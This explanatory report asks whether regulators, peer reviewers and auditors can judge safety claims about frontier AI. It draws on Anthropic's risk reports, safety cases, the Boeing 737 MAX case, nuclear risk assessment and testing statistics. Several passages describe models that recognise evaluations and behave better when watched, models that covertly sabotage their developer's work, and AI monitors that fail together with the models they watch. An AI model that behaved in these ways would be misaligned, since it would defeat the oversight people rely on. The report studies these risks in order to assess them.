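# Are the institutions that judge technological safety claims adequate for complex AI systems?

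## What is a safety claim, and who decides whether to believe it?

A safety claim is a statement that a system's risk of causing a stated harm is below a stated level, under stated conditions of use. Drug companies make such claims to the agencies that license medicines, and aircraft manufacturers make them to aviation authorities. Companies that train frontier AI models, usually called developers, now make them too, mostly in documents they publish themselves. Frontier AI models are general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Most people who would suffer if a claim were wrong cannot check it, so they depend on institutions to check it for them. How well those institutions can check claims about frontier AI is disputed.

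A claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) shows the difficulty. The company, which develops the Claude models, assessed four kinds of catastrophic risk, including risk from automated research. A model that could do the work of whole research teams in weapons, energy or AI itself might upset the balance of power between nations. If it also had dangerous goals of its own, people might lose control of it. Anthropic judged the risk of such a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, to be "very low" because the model was far from able to automate this research.

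The evidence was mixed. Opus 4.6 solved on average about 21 of the 45 problems in the hard part of SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software-repair tasks. On one internal suite of machine-learning tasks it scored at or near the ceiling. On another it scored 0.613, above the 0.6 limit Anthropic had set for ruling out equivalence with an entry-level researcher. The internal tests therefore no longer supported the claim, and Anthropic relied mostly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether the model, with better tooling, would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none of them thought so.

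To believe the claim, a stranger would first need to know what "very low" means. They would want to see the survey questions as well as the summary, and to hear from someone who understands AI research, and whose job doesn't depend on Anthropic, whether the opinions of 16 staff members are enough evidence for the claim. It would also matter whether the staff had in mind the model now on sale, because Anthropic noted that some of their experience came from earlier versions.

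### The parts of a claim

NIST, the US standards agency, takes its definition of a claim from an international engineering standard. A claim is a true-or-false statement that sets limits on a property, and on the uncertainty about it, for a given period and under stated conditions. In a safety claim, the property is risk, and the statement must specify the system, the harm, the level of risk, the conditions of use and the period. "This model is safe" specifies only the system, so no observation could show it to be false.

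Few real claims have all five parts in a precise form. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches an imaginary claim that does, which is useful to compare with Anthropic's.

| Part | Buhl and colleagues' illustration | Anthropic's February claim |
|---|---|---|
| System | A model with 1 trillion parameters | Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models |
| Harm | An event that kills 1,000 people or more | A catastrophe that follows from automated research |
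| Level of risk | Below one in ten million per year | "Very low" |
| Conditions of use | Open to anyone with a free account, while an AI monitor flags misuse to staff | Anthropic's own use and public release, as of early 2026 |
| Period | Until the model's abilities outgrow a set safety margin | No fixed end; a new report every three to six months |

Anthropic said it gave no number because the probabilities are hard to assess and its staff had no consensus on a specific likelihood. That is a fair reason, and an invented figure would have been worse. But without a number, a reader cannot say what evidence would refute the claim.

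A safety claim also depends on what the risk is compared with. Anthropic distinguishes between the risk its systems add to that already posed by other developers' systems and the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. It asserted that both were very low. The two can differ, since a company may truthfully say that it adds little to a danger that is already large.

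By August 2026, Anthropic was less confident about its newest model because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered gains in ability, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

### Four kinds of claim about AI

Developers make four kinds of safety claim, and each kind can fail in its own way.

The simplest safety claim is that a model cannot do something. For example, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups produce novel chemical or biological weapons. Testers check a claim like this by trying to get the model to do the thing. If they fail, how strongly that supports the claim depends on how well they drew out the model's full ability, a process researchers call elicitation.

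A developer may instead claim that a model does not tend to do something, whether or not it could. For example, Anthropic did not believe that Opus 4.6 had coherent dangerous goals that would lead it to sabotage the company's work. The evidence for such a claim comes from watching how the model behaves in many situations, most of them staged. If the model can tell that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), its good behaviour in tests may reveal little about how it behaves elsewhere.

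Other claims are about safeguards. Anthropic conceded that Opus 4.6 knew a great deal of biology and chemistry, so for known weapons it relied on safeguards around the model: classifiers that screen conversations as they happen, vetting of users who are exempt from the screening, and controls against theft of the model. These safeguards can fail even if the model doesn't change. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that a classifier had had a gap for eleven months without the company noticing, and revised its earlier risk rating as a result.

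The broadest claim is that overall risk is low, as in the February claim about research. Such a claim usually combines several narrower ones, which may fail together. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that if its models turned out to be very capable of acting covertly, many of its other conclusions about misalignment would fail too. An overall claim also assumes that the developer has thought of every important route to disaster. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepted much of the August argument but rejected this assumption, arguing that explaining why eight listed routes are unlikely does not rule out unlisted ones.

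### How developers make, release and change a model

A developer trains a large network on a very large amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers (the weights) until it predicts the text well. Further training with human feedback and practice tasks turns it into a usable assistant. Engineers do not specify the resulting abilities one by one, so they have to use evaluations to find out what they have built. Evaluations are tests of what a model can do, tends to do or can be made to do, and engineers often run them on unfinished versions called checkpoints.

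Developers often start using a model before they release it. Anthropic, for example, used Opus 4.6 internally before offering it to the public. Customers reach such a model through a website or an API, a connection that lets their own software send it requests. After release, the developer can still retrain the model or alter its safeguards, and customers build tools around it that extend what it can do. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks.

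Most developers' safety claims appear in two kinds of document. A system card, released with a model, reports the developer's tests and safety findings. A risk report gives the developer's argument about how much risk its models pose. Anthropic's risk reports cover all its models, including those it uses only internally, and the measures meant to contain them. Both kinds of document depend heavily on wording. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected the summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, changing the alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the document (Anthropic, 2026). Without the correction note, a reader could not have known whether the change fixed an editing error or reflected a new judgement.

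### Who does the checking

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard that defines terms for checking, sorts checks by who performs them. In a first-party check, the maker examines its own product or hires a consultant whose work it controls. In a second-party check, the examiner is a buyer or a body that represents users' interests, and the standard counts regulators among these bodies. In a third-party check, the examiner must be independent of the maker and have no interest in the product as a user.

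Developers sometimes have the same document reviewed both internally and externally. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) appeared with one review by Anthropic colleagues and another by METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models. But outside review is often optional. Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, could request an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

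Three institutions do most of the judging from outside, and they decide different things.

A regulator is a public body with legal power to decide whether a maker may sell or operate a product. It uses evidence that the maker must supply and often its own inspections. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists nuclear power, banking, and food and drug manufacturing among the industries where on-site examination is common. A regulator can typically refuse permission, demand changes or order a product off the market.

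In peer review, researchers read a colleague's paper and advise a journal or conference on whether to publish it. They usually see the manuscript and whatever the authors attach to it, and they have no power over the product the paper describes.

An independent assessor gives an opinion on a company's claim. Charnock and colleagues found that in AI this has mostly meant testing versions of a model through an API. The assessor sends the model requests and studies the replies, but does not see how the company itself uses or monitors it. An audit goes further, systematically checking claims and practices against a standard using non-public information. In both cases, the assessor's main power is to publish the findings, unless a law or contract attaches consequences to them. Even that power may be limited because, according to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence the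 timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public material.

### Safety cases

All these institutions want assurance, which means giving someone other than the maker justified confidence that a claim is true. Test results alone do not provide it, because someone still has to explain why they support the conclusion. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes an argument as the bridge between what we know or assume and the claim. A safety case sets out that argument in writing. It links a top-level safety claim, through smaller claims, to evidence, and the system is presumed unsafe until the argument is convincing. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the current standard on assurance, uses the same three elements of claim, argument and evidence.

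Anthropic wrote its February argument in prose. As a safety case it would look roughly like this:

- Claim: the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low.
- Argument: such a catastrophe requires a model that can fully automate research in some key field, and Opus 4.6 cannot.
  - Sub-claim: Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate AI research.
    - Evidence: the staff survey and the test scores.
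  - Sub-claim: a model that cannot automate AI research cannot automate other key fields either.
    - Evidence: none beyond Anthropic's statement that it uses AI research as an "early proxy".
  - Sub-claim: short of full automation, the model will not speed research up dangerously.
    - Evidence: an estimate that progress has been fairly steady, in which Anthropic has low confidence.

Nearly all the evidence supports one branch of the argument, which is easy to miss in the prose. METR (2026) agreed with the claim but judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish it.

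Safety cases entered formal use in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Usually, a developer prepares the case, a reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator acts on it. Buhl and colleagues favour the method for AI because it makes hidden assumptions explicit. They concede that there is little empirical evidence that it works, and that critics think it can create false confidence.

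Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" and left out much of the method. Engineers start a safety case at the beginning of design and maintain it until the system is retired. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its makers took throughout development, and testing is only one step. AI developers tend to write their case at the end, arguing that they tested a finished model and found nothing wrong. The *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute, breaks a claim about cyberattack risk into sub-claims and links them to tests. Feakins and colleagues object that one sub-claim, that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, rests on evidence with no argument connecting the two. A case like that can become what safety engineers call paper safety, a document that merely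 confirms a decision someone has already made.

### Six tests of adequacy

An institution that judges safety claims can fall short in six ways, so there are six things to ask about it.

- Competence: do its people understand the system well enough to spot a bad argument?
- Access to information: can they see the evidence the claim depends on, or only what the maker chooses to show?
- Independence: can they reach an unwelcome conclusion without losing money, work or future access?
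- Sound method: could their tests and reasoning have shown the claim to be false?
- Authority to act: does anything happen if they reject the claim?
- Speed: do they finish while the answer still applies to the system in use?

Brundage and colleagues include similar demands in their design for audits of AI developers. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much an auditor must rely on the company's word.

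The answers depend on the claim. An assessor with only API access can rerun a public software benchmark and say with some authority whether Opus 4.6 solves about half of the hard problems, but cannot tell whether Anthropic's controls against model theft work, because those controls are inside the company. Peer reviewers may be good judges of a new method for detecting deception in models and still have no way to learn whether a developer applied it to the model it sells. Rerunning the benchmarks would do little to settle the February claim, because an outsider would most need to examine 16 employees' answers to a questionnaire.

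## How do regulators judge safety claims about drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors?

In medicine, aviation and nuclear power, a company must convince a public agency that its product is safe enough before it may sell or operate it. The agencies set out in advance what evidence they will accept. Drug regulators rely mainly on experiments on people, aircraft regulators use engineering analysis and test flights, and nuclear regulators use analysis of accidents that have mostly never happened. The examples here are American because the fullest inquiries into regulatory failure concern US agencies.

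### Drugs

Before 1938, an American company could sell a new medicine without showing that it was safe. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison. Its staff checked the flavour, appearance and smell but not the toxicity. The mixture killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no power to act against a drug merely because it was unsafe. It could seize the bottles only because the company had called the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not. Congress responded in 1938 with a law that made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

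Under that law, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960 the company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who handled the application, thought the safety data were thin and kept returning it as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. She did not know that the drug harmed unborn children, but while she was still asking questions, doctors abroad linked it to severe limb defects. Thalidomide eventually injured more than 10,000 children worldwide. The United States escaped most of the harm, but not all, because the law had let Merrell, with little supervision, give tablets to over a thousand doctors to try on their patients.

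In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval of new drugs, tightened control over their experimental use, and required companies to show through well-controlled studies that a drug works. This evidence also matters for safety, because nobody can judge whether a side effect is acceptable without knowing what the patient gains.

A company now starts with laboratory and animal tests, and must then notify the FDA, which has 30 days to object, before testing the drug in people. In Phase 1, researchers look for a safe dose, usually in 20 to 100 people. In Phase 2, they give the drug to up to several hundred patients, looking for common side effects and signs of benefit. In Phase 3, they compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to about 3,000 patients. Researchers normally assign patients to the groups at random. They also normally commit to their main analysis before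 they see the results, so that they cannot pick whichever comparison makes the drug look best.

The company then sends the FDA its data on individual patients as well as its conclusions. Agency statisticians can rerun the analysis or try a different one, and inspectors can visit hospitals and factories to compare the submitted data with the original records. Any approval is for a stated use and dose, but doctors may prescribe the drug for other purposes.

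Even a trial of 3,000 people can easily miss a rare harm. Companies must therefore report serious, unexpected side effects within 15 days of learning of them, and doctors and patients can also send in reports. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Millions of people had taken it by the time its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004, after a long trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

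### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs through type certification. The manufacturer and the agency first settle which regulations apply. The manufacturer then writes certification plans that explain how it will show compliance with each one, by calculation, laboratory test or flight test. Someone must then confirm that the evidence meets the rule, a step the FAA calls a finding of compliance.

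Engineers list the ways each aircraft system could fail and classify each failure by its effect on the flight. Failures with worse effects must be rarer. A "hazardous" failure may occur no more than about once in ten million flight hours, and a "catastrophic" one no more than about once in a billion. For a new version of an approved aircraft, the Changed Product Rule lets the manufacturer reassess only the parts it has changed and the areas those changes affect.

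The FAA authorises employees of the manufacturer to make some of the findings on its behalf, while the manufacturer still pays their salaries. This creates an obvious conflict of interest, but it gives the regulator access to expertise that it could not easily hire. Most aviation authorities delegate in this way, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA convened the review panel from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign or regional authorities.

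Aviation safety also depends on reporting and investigation after certification. Manufacturers must report certain failures to the FAA within 24 hours of identifying them, and airlines must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and serious incidents immediately. The board investigates independently of the FAA. It cannot change rules, but it publishes recommendations that the FAA must answer. NASA runs a separate confidential scheme in which pilots can report their own mistakes with some protection from penalties. Partly as a result, flying had become very safe by 2019. In the preceding five years there had been about one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide, and one passenger had died in a US airline accident in more than ten years.

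### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two of the crashes in that period involved the same new aircraft, the Boeing 737 MAX. A Lion Air flight crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. Together they killed 346 people on board. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and its tone is prosecutorial, but it draws on some 600,000 pages of records and on interviews with the managers involved.

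The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher on the wing. In some manoeuvres they made the nose tend to rise, and the pilot's controls did not respond as smoothly as the rules require. Boeing added software called MCAS to correct this. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

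In its case for the MCAS software, Boeing assumed that pilots would notice and correct a mistaken activation within about four seconds. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move it a little over 1 degree, which a pilot should be able to overcome. The assumption hardly mattered in the original design, because MCAS could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees at a time, which took just over two seconds. After test pilots found in March 2016 that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing let MCAS act at lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A pilot who took ten seconds to respond would now face the full 2.5 degrees, and MCAS could then activate again.

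Boeing had reason to doubt the four-second figure. In a simulator in November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no sign that Boeing ever told the FAA, and the company replied that no rule had required it to.

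The review panel could find no studies to support the FAA's guidance, which allowed three seconds for a pilot to react. That figure went back at least to 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly, and was meant for test pilots who knew which fault was coming. NASA had found that airline pilots took much longer, even when they expected the event.

The probabilities also depended on a generous assumption. Boeing had classed an MCAS failure as hazardous, which required a probability of no more than one in ten million. To reach that figure, its analysts multiplied the chance of the failure by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight range. The failure itself could then be as likely as one in ten thousand. The panel noted that this was not standard practice and that the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests.

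#### Who checked it

Boeing itself judged most of the safety claims about its 737 MAX. The FAA began by delegating to Boeing the acceptance of about 40% of the 91 certification plans, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of them. It had at first kept the approval of two safety analyses covering MCAS, the aircraft's flight-control software, for itself. In December 2016 it accepted one and passed the approval to Boeing's delegated staff. In January 2017 it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, and at the same time let Boeing approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the aircraft two months later.

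The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, while Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500. The office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, and some of them were new to the work. FAA staff wrote 88 issue papers, in which the agency works through unusual features of a design, but none dealt specifically with MCAS.

In 2013 a group of Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. They noted in their minutes that calling MCAS new might bring "greater certification and training impact". An employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed to the plan. More training could have been expensive for Boeing, which had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each of the 200 aircraft it had ordered if the FAA required simulator sessions for pilots who already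 flew the older 737.

#### What the FAA did not know

On the day Boeing's managers approved the stronger version of MCAS, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and Boeing did not update the certification plans to describe it. In 2015 and again in 2016, authorised representatives inside Boeing had asked about the danger of relying on a single sensor, but they did not pass their concerns to the FAA.

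Boeing denies hiding anything. It told the committee that its employees had repeatedly described MCAS to the FAA by name and as "new", and that FAA staff had seen the expanded version in flight tests. The committee accepted that Boeing had disclosed the system's existence, and that MCAS was technically part of speed trim. But the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in 2020 that Boeing had not reported "the scope and potential safety impacts" of the changes, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020). The review panel explained that both accounts could be largely true because the information reached the FAA in fragments, in many documents and through separate groups, so nobody there could see what the whole system did.

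In both crashes, a faulty sensor set off MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. It did so more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight. Nine days after that crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that did not mention MCAS, and the model stayed in service until the second crash.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general's office concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established procedure, and that the procedure had still led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. An unfinished internal FAA review also found no breach of the rules. The panel believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. That counterfactual is plausible because Boeing had earlier used MCAS on an Air Force tanker, where the software took readings from at least two sensors and pilots could override it by pulling back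 on the controls.

When Boeing sought to return the MAX to service, the FAA made the findings on the design changes itself, HSToday reported. Even then, investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The inspector general's office made 14 recommendations in 2021 and still lists two as open, including one to update the Changed Product Rule.

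The FAA had the authority to refuse the certificate, but it lacked information and had too few experienced engineers to notice that the information was missing.

### Nuclear reactors

Early reactor licensing relied on a list of serious accidents that a plant had to withstand, such as the sudden break of a large cooling pipe. This approach did not estimate how likely a worse accident was, so engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment to do so.

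The method uses two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safety system, which either works or fails. A fault tree starts from one of those failures and works back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. If several independent faults must all occur to cause the failure, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one fault is enough, the analyst adds the probabilities, which is accurate as long as they are small.

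Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses its outside electricity supply once in 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. It has two emergency generators, and each fails to start 2% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail with a probability of 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. But contaminated fuel or a repeated maintenance error could disable both at once, and the analyst puts the probability of that at 0.001. The fault tree therefore gives 0.0014 for the loss of all emergency power. Suppose also that, one time in ten, outside power returns too late to save the reactor core.

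| After outside power fails | Calculation | Times per year |
|---|---|---|
| At least one generator starts | 0.05 × 0.9986 | 0.04993 |
| Both fail, but outside power returns in time | 0.05 × 0.0014 × 0.9 | 0.000063 |
| Both fail, and power returns too late | 0.05 × 0.0014 × 0.1 | 0.000007 |

Core damage would follow about once in 140,000 years of operation. An analyst who forgot the shared cause would estimate it at once in 500,000 years, and nothing in the calculation would show the mistake. At Fukushima in 2011, the shared cause was a tsunami, which knocked out nearly all the emergency generators at once.

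The first full use of the method was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed for the US government. It estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and its summary compared the danger to the public with that from meteorites. Critics objected to the study's data, its treatment of failures with a shared cause, and the confidence of its summary. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study.

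In its 1978 report, the Lewis committee called the method sound and said regulators should use it more. It also found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results, and it could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. It said the summary described the study's contents poorly. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable.

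Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. The Reactor Safety Study had identified small leaks and human error as larger dangers than the large pipe break that dominated licensing, so its ranking of dangers was useful even though its estimate of total risk was not. The NRC went on to use such assessments widely, alongside the older engineering rules. For AI, this is a reason to be wary of a figure like the one in Buhl and colleagues' hypothetical claim, a risk below one in ten million per year, though the structure of the argument may be useful long before the number can be trusted.

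### What these regulators rely on

All three agencies judge a technology for a defined use, an advantage that is easy to overlook. The FDA approves a drug for particular patients at a particular dose, the FAA certifies an aircraft for a range of speeds and altitudes, and the NRC licenses a reactor for one site. Frontier AI models mostly lack a defined use, since developers sell the same model to programmers, doctors and schoolchildren. A developer can still make a narrow safety claim about a specific use. But Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it, and a check at the point of sale would miss that harm.

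Regulators also need the design to stay the same while they examine it. A drug's molecule does not change after the trials. The Boeing 737 MAX took almost five years to certify, and a single redesign in the fourth year left the paperwork out of date. Frontier AI changes much faster. Developers could freeze a version for examination, but few customers would still want it after a review as long as an aircraft's.

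Nuclear engineers know how often pumps and valves fail, and pathologists know what a damaged liver looks like. AI researchers have less complete knowledge of how their systems fail. They know some common failures, such as users talking a model out of its safeguards, but they cannot divide a neural network into parts with separate, measured failure rates. Shared causes of failure are a serious problem in AI too. Anthropic, for example, acknowledged that a model skilled at covert action would undermine many of its other conclusions. Aviation is losing some of its advantage over AI in understanding failures. The Joint Authorities Technical Review warned that methods designed for simpler systems may not cover complex software adequately.

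The 737 had been in service for half a century when the MAX appeared. The MAX's designers reused assumptions from earlier aircraft, and a long record made those assumptions look safer than they were. Experience with an AI model can build up faster, because millions of people may use a new one within days. This can reveal common faults quickly, but it is much weaker evidence about rare catastrophes or about the next model, which may have abilities that its predecessor lacked.

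Regulators of drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors also have large staffs. The FDA had a little under 20,000 employees in early 2025, before the government announced that it would cut about 3,500 of them. The FAA has about 45,000, most of whom run air traffic control, and the NRC has nearly 3,000. No government has a body of comparable size for testing AI. But a large staff doesn't always mean close oversight of each company. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 24 engineers, and an AI regulator with a few hundred good specialists might give each developer closer attention than Boeing received.

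### Can regulators start from ignorance?

None of these agencies began with such advantages. In 1937 the FDA had almost no evidence about new drugs and no right to demand any. American companies had been running nuclear power stations for well over a decade before anyone produced a full estimate of the risk. Since these regulators started before they thoroughly understood the technology, the fact that AI testing is immature does not prove that governments cannot regulate AI in the same way. They may only be at an early stage.

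Drug and nuclear regulators learned from disasters. Major reforms followed the sulfanilamide and thalidomide disasters and the accident at Three Mile Island. The damage in each case was limited enough that people could investigate it and write new rules. Some of the harms that AI developers assess, such as people losing control of a highly capable system, might leave no such opportunity. Regulators can still learn from more ordinary harms, such as fraud or bad medical advice, if someone reports the failures and an independent body investigates them.

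Kelsey's case also shows that a regulator can sometimes prevent a disaster without understanding it. She blocked thalidomide without knowing what it did to unborn children, because the law required Merrell to show that the drug was safe and she could see that the company had not done so. To do this, she needed the company's data, enough training to recognise how weak the data were, and the power to keep refusing approval.

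## How much can testing prove about rare failures?

Kelsey could refuse thalidomide because Merrell's evidence was weak. Suppose instead that a company has tested its product thoroughly and nothing has gone wrong. How strongly this supports a safety claim depends on how many tests the company ran and how rare it claims the failure is. For the rarest failures, which are often the worst, no practical number of tests is enough.

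### The 3/n limit

Imagine a system that fails with the same probability, p, each time someone uses it. It gets through one trial without failing with probability 1 − p, and through n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean run would take surprising luck. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot reject is the solution of

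(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. The true rate could be zero, but the trials alone cannot prove that.

The limit for catastrophic failures of an aircraft is about one in a billion flight hours. To show by testing alone that an aircraft meets this limit, engineers would need three billion flight hours without a failure. Flying day and night, one aircraft would take about 340,000 years to complete them, and a thousand aircraft would take about 340 years.

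The numbers for cars are smaller but still daunting. *Driving to Safety*, a study by Kalra and Paddock (2016) for the research organisation RAND, started from the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no worse. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to do this. If one person died during the test, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet.

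Suppose a tester holds 10,000 conversations with an AI model and gets no dangerous answers. The upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers is then 3 in 10,000. If people have a billion conversations with the model each week, the test is consistent with up to 300,000 dangerous answers a week. To lower the bound to one a week, the tester would need three billion conversations without a dangerous answer.

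Testing is much better at refuting claims that failures are rare than at proving them. If a developer claimed a failure rate of one in a billion, a single dangerous answer among 10,000 tested would be almost conclusive evidence against the claim.

### Why software engineers could not get round the limit

When software began to control airliners in the 1980s, engineers had to decide how much to trust it. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers who tested ten copies at once would wait an average of about 114,000 years for the first failure.

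Engineers fix the faults they find, so they might hope to predict a program's reliability by extrapolating from its improvement after each fix. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years.

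Testers tend to find common faults before rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so engineers who want to rely only on a failure-free test run must restart the run after every fix.

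#### Prior knowledge

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and a test without failures should add to that knowledge. Littlewood and Strigini examined this idea with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives. If an observer who knows almost nothing in advance sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failing, they should give it a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure. They can be 95% confident only that it will run without failure for the next 53 hours.

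Strong prior belief improves these figures, but most of the resulting confidence then comes from the belief rather than the test. In one of their examples, an observer wants to conclude that a system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, but has time to test it for only a thousand. The observer must have put the chance at about 46% before the test, because a thousand hours without failure raises it by only four percentage points.

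That initial confidence could come from a design method's record or from mathematical proof, but both have limits. If a design method has produced eight highly reliable systems out of eight, an observer with no other information should still allow a one-in-ten chance that the ninth will fall short. This estimate assumes that the ninth system resembles the others, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are. Mathematical proof can rule out whole classes of error, and computers can now check much harder proofs than they could in 1993. But a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and the description may omit something important.

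#### Redundant versions

Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. Suppose three versions each fail once in a million executions, and the program runs once a second. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli calculated that without independence, the system could fail as often as once in 100 hours. Testing could not easily settle which figure is closer to the truth, because coinciding failures may be too rare to observe in a century.

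John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everyone, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Redundancy still helps, but much less than multiplying the versions' failure probabilities would imply. AI developers who use one model to monitor another have the same problem, especially if both models were trained on similar data.

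#### How regulators responded

Regulators approved software anyway. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, an official at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, as admitting that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, an airliner it had certified. The one-in-a-billion requirement for aircraft excluded software faults, and the standard for aviation software specified good engineering practice instead of a failure rate. Britain's nuclear regulator was more cautious. Under its guidance, a plant's designers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed better protection also had to have a separate safety system.

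Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found their basic argument still valid two decades later. They said they had not set a fixed numerical limit, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but engineers then had to ask whether the simulation was realistic and whether it could detect a wrong answer. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, was more optimistic. He argued that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but conceded that doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case.

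### What 271 million driverless miles can show

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, now has far more real-world evidence than any test programme could have given it. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The approximate counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes.

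| Outcome | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 180 | 1,020 | 82% fewer |
| Crash in which an airbag inflated | 80 | 440 | 82% fewer |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |

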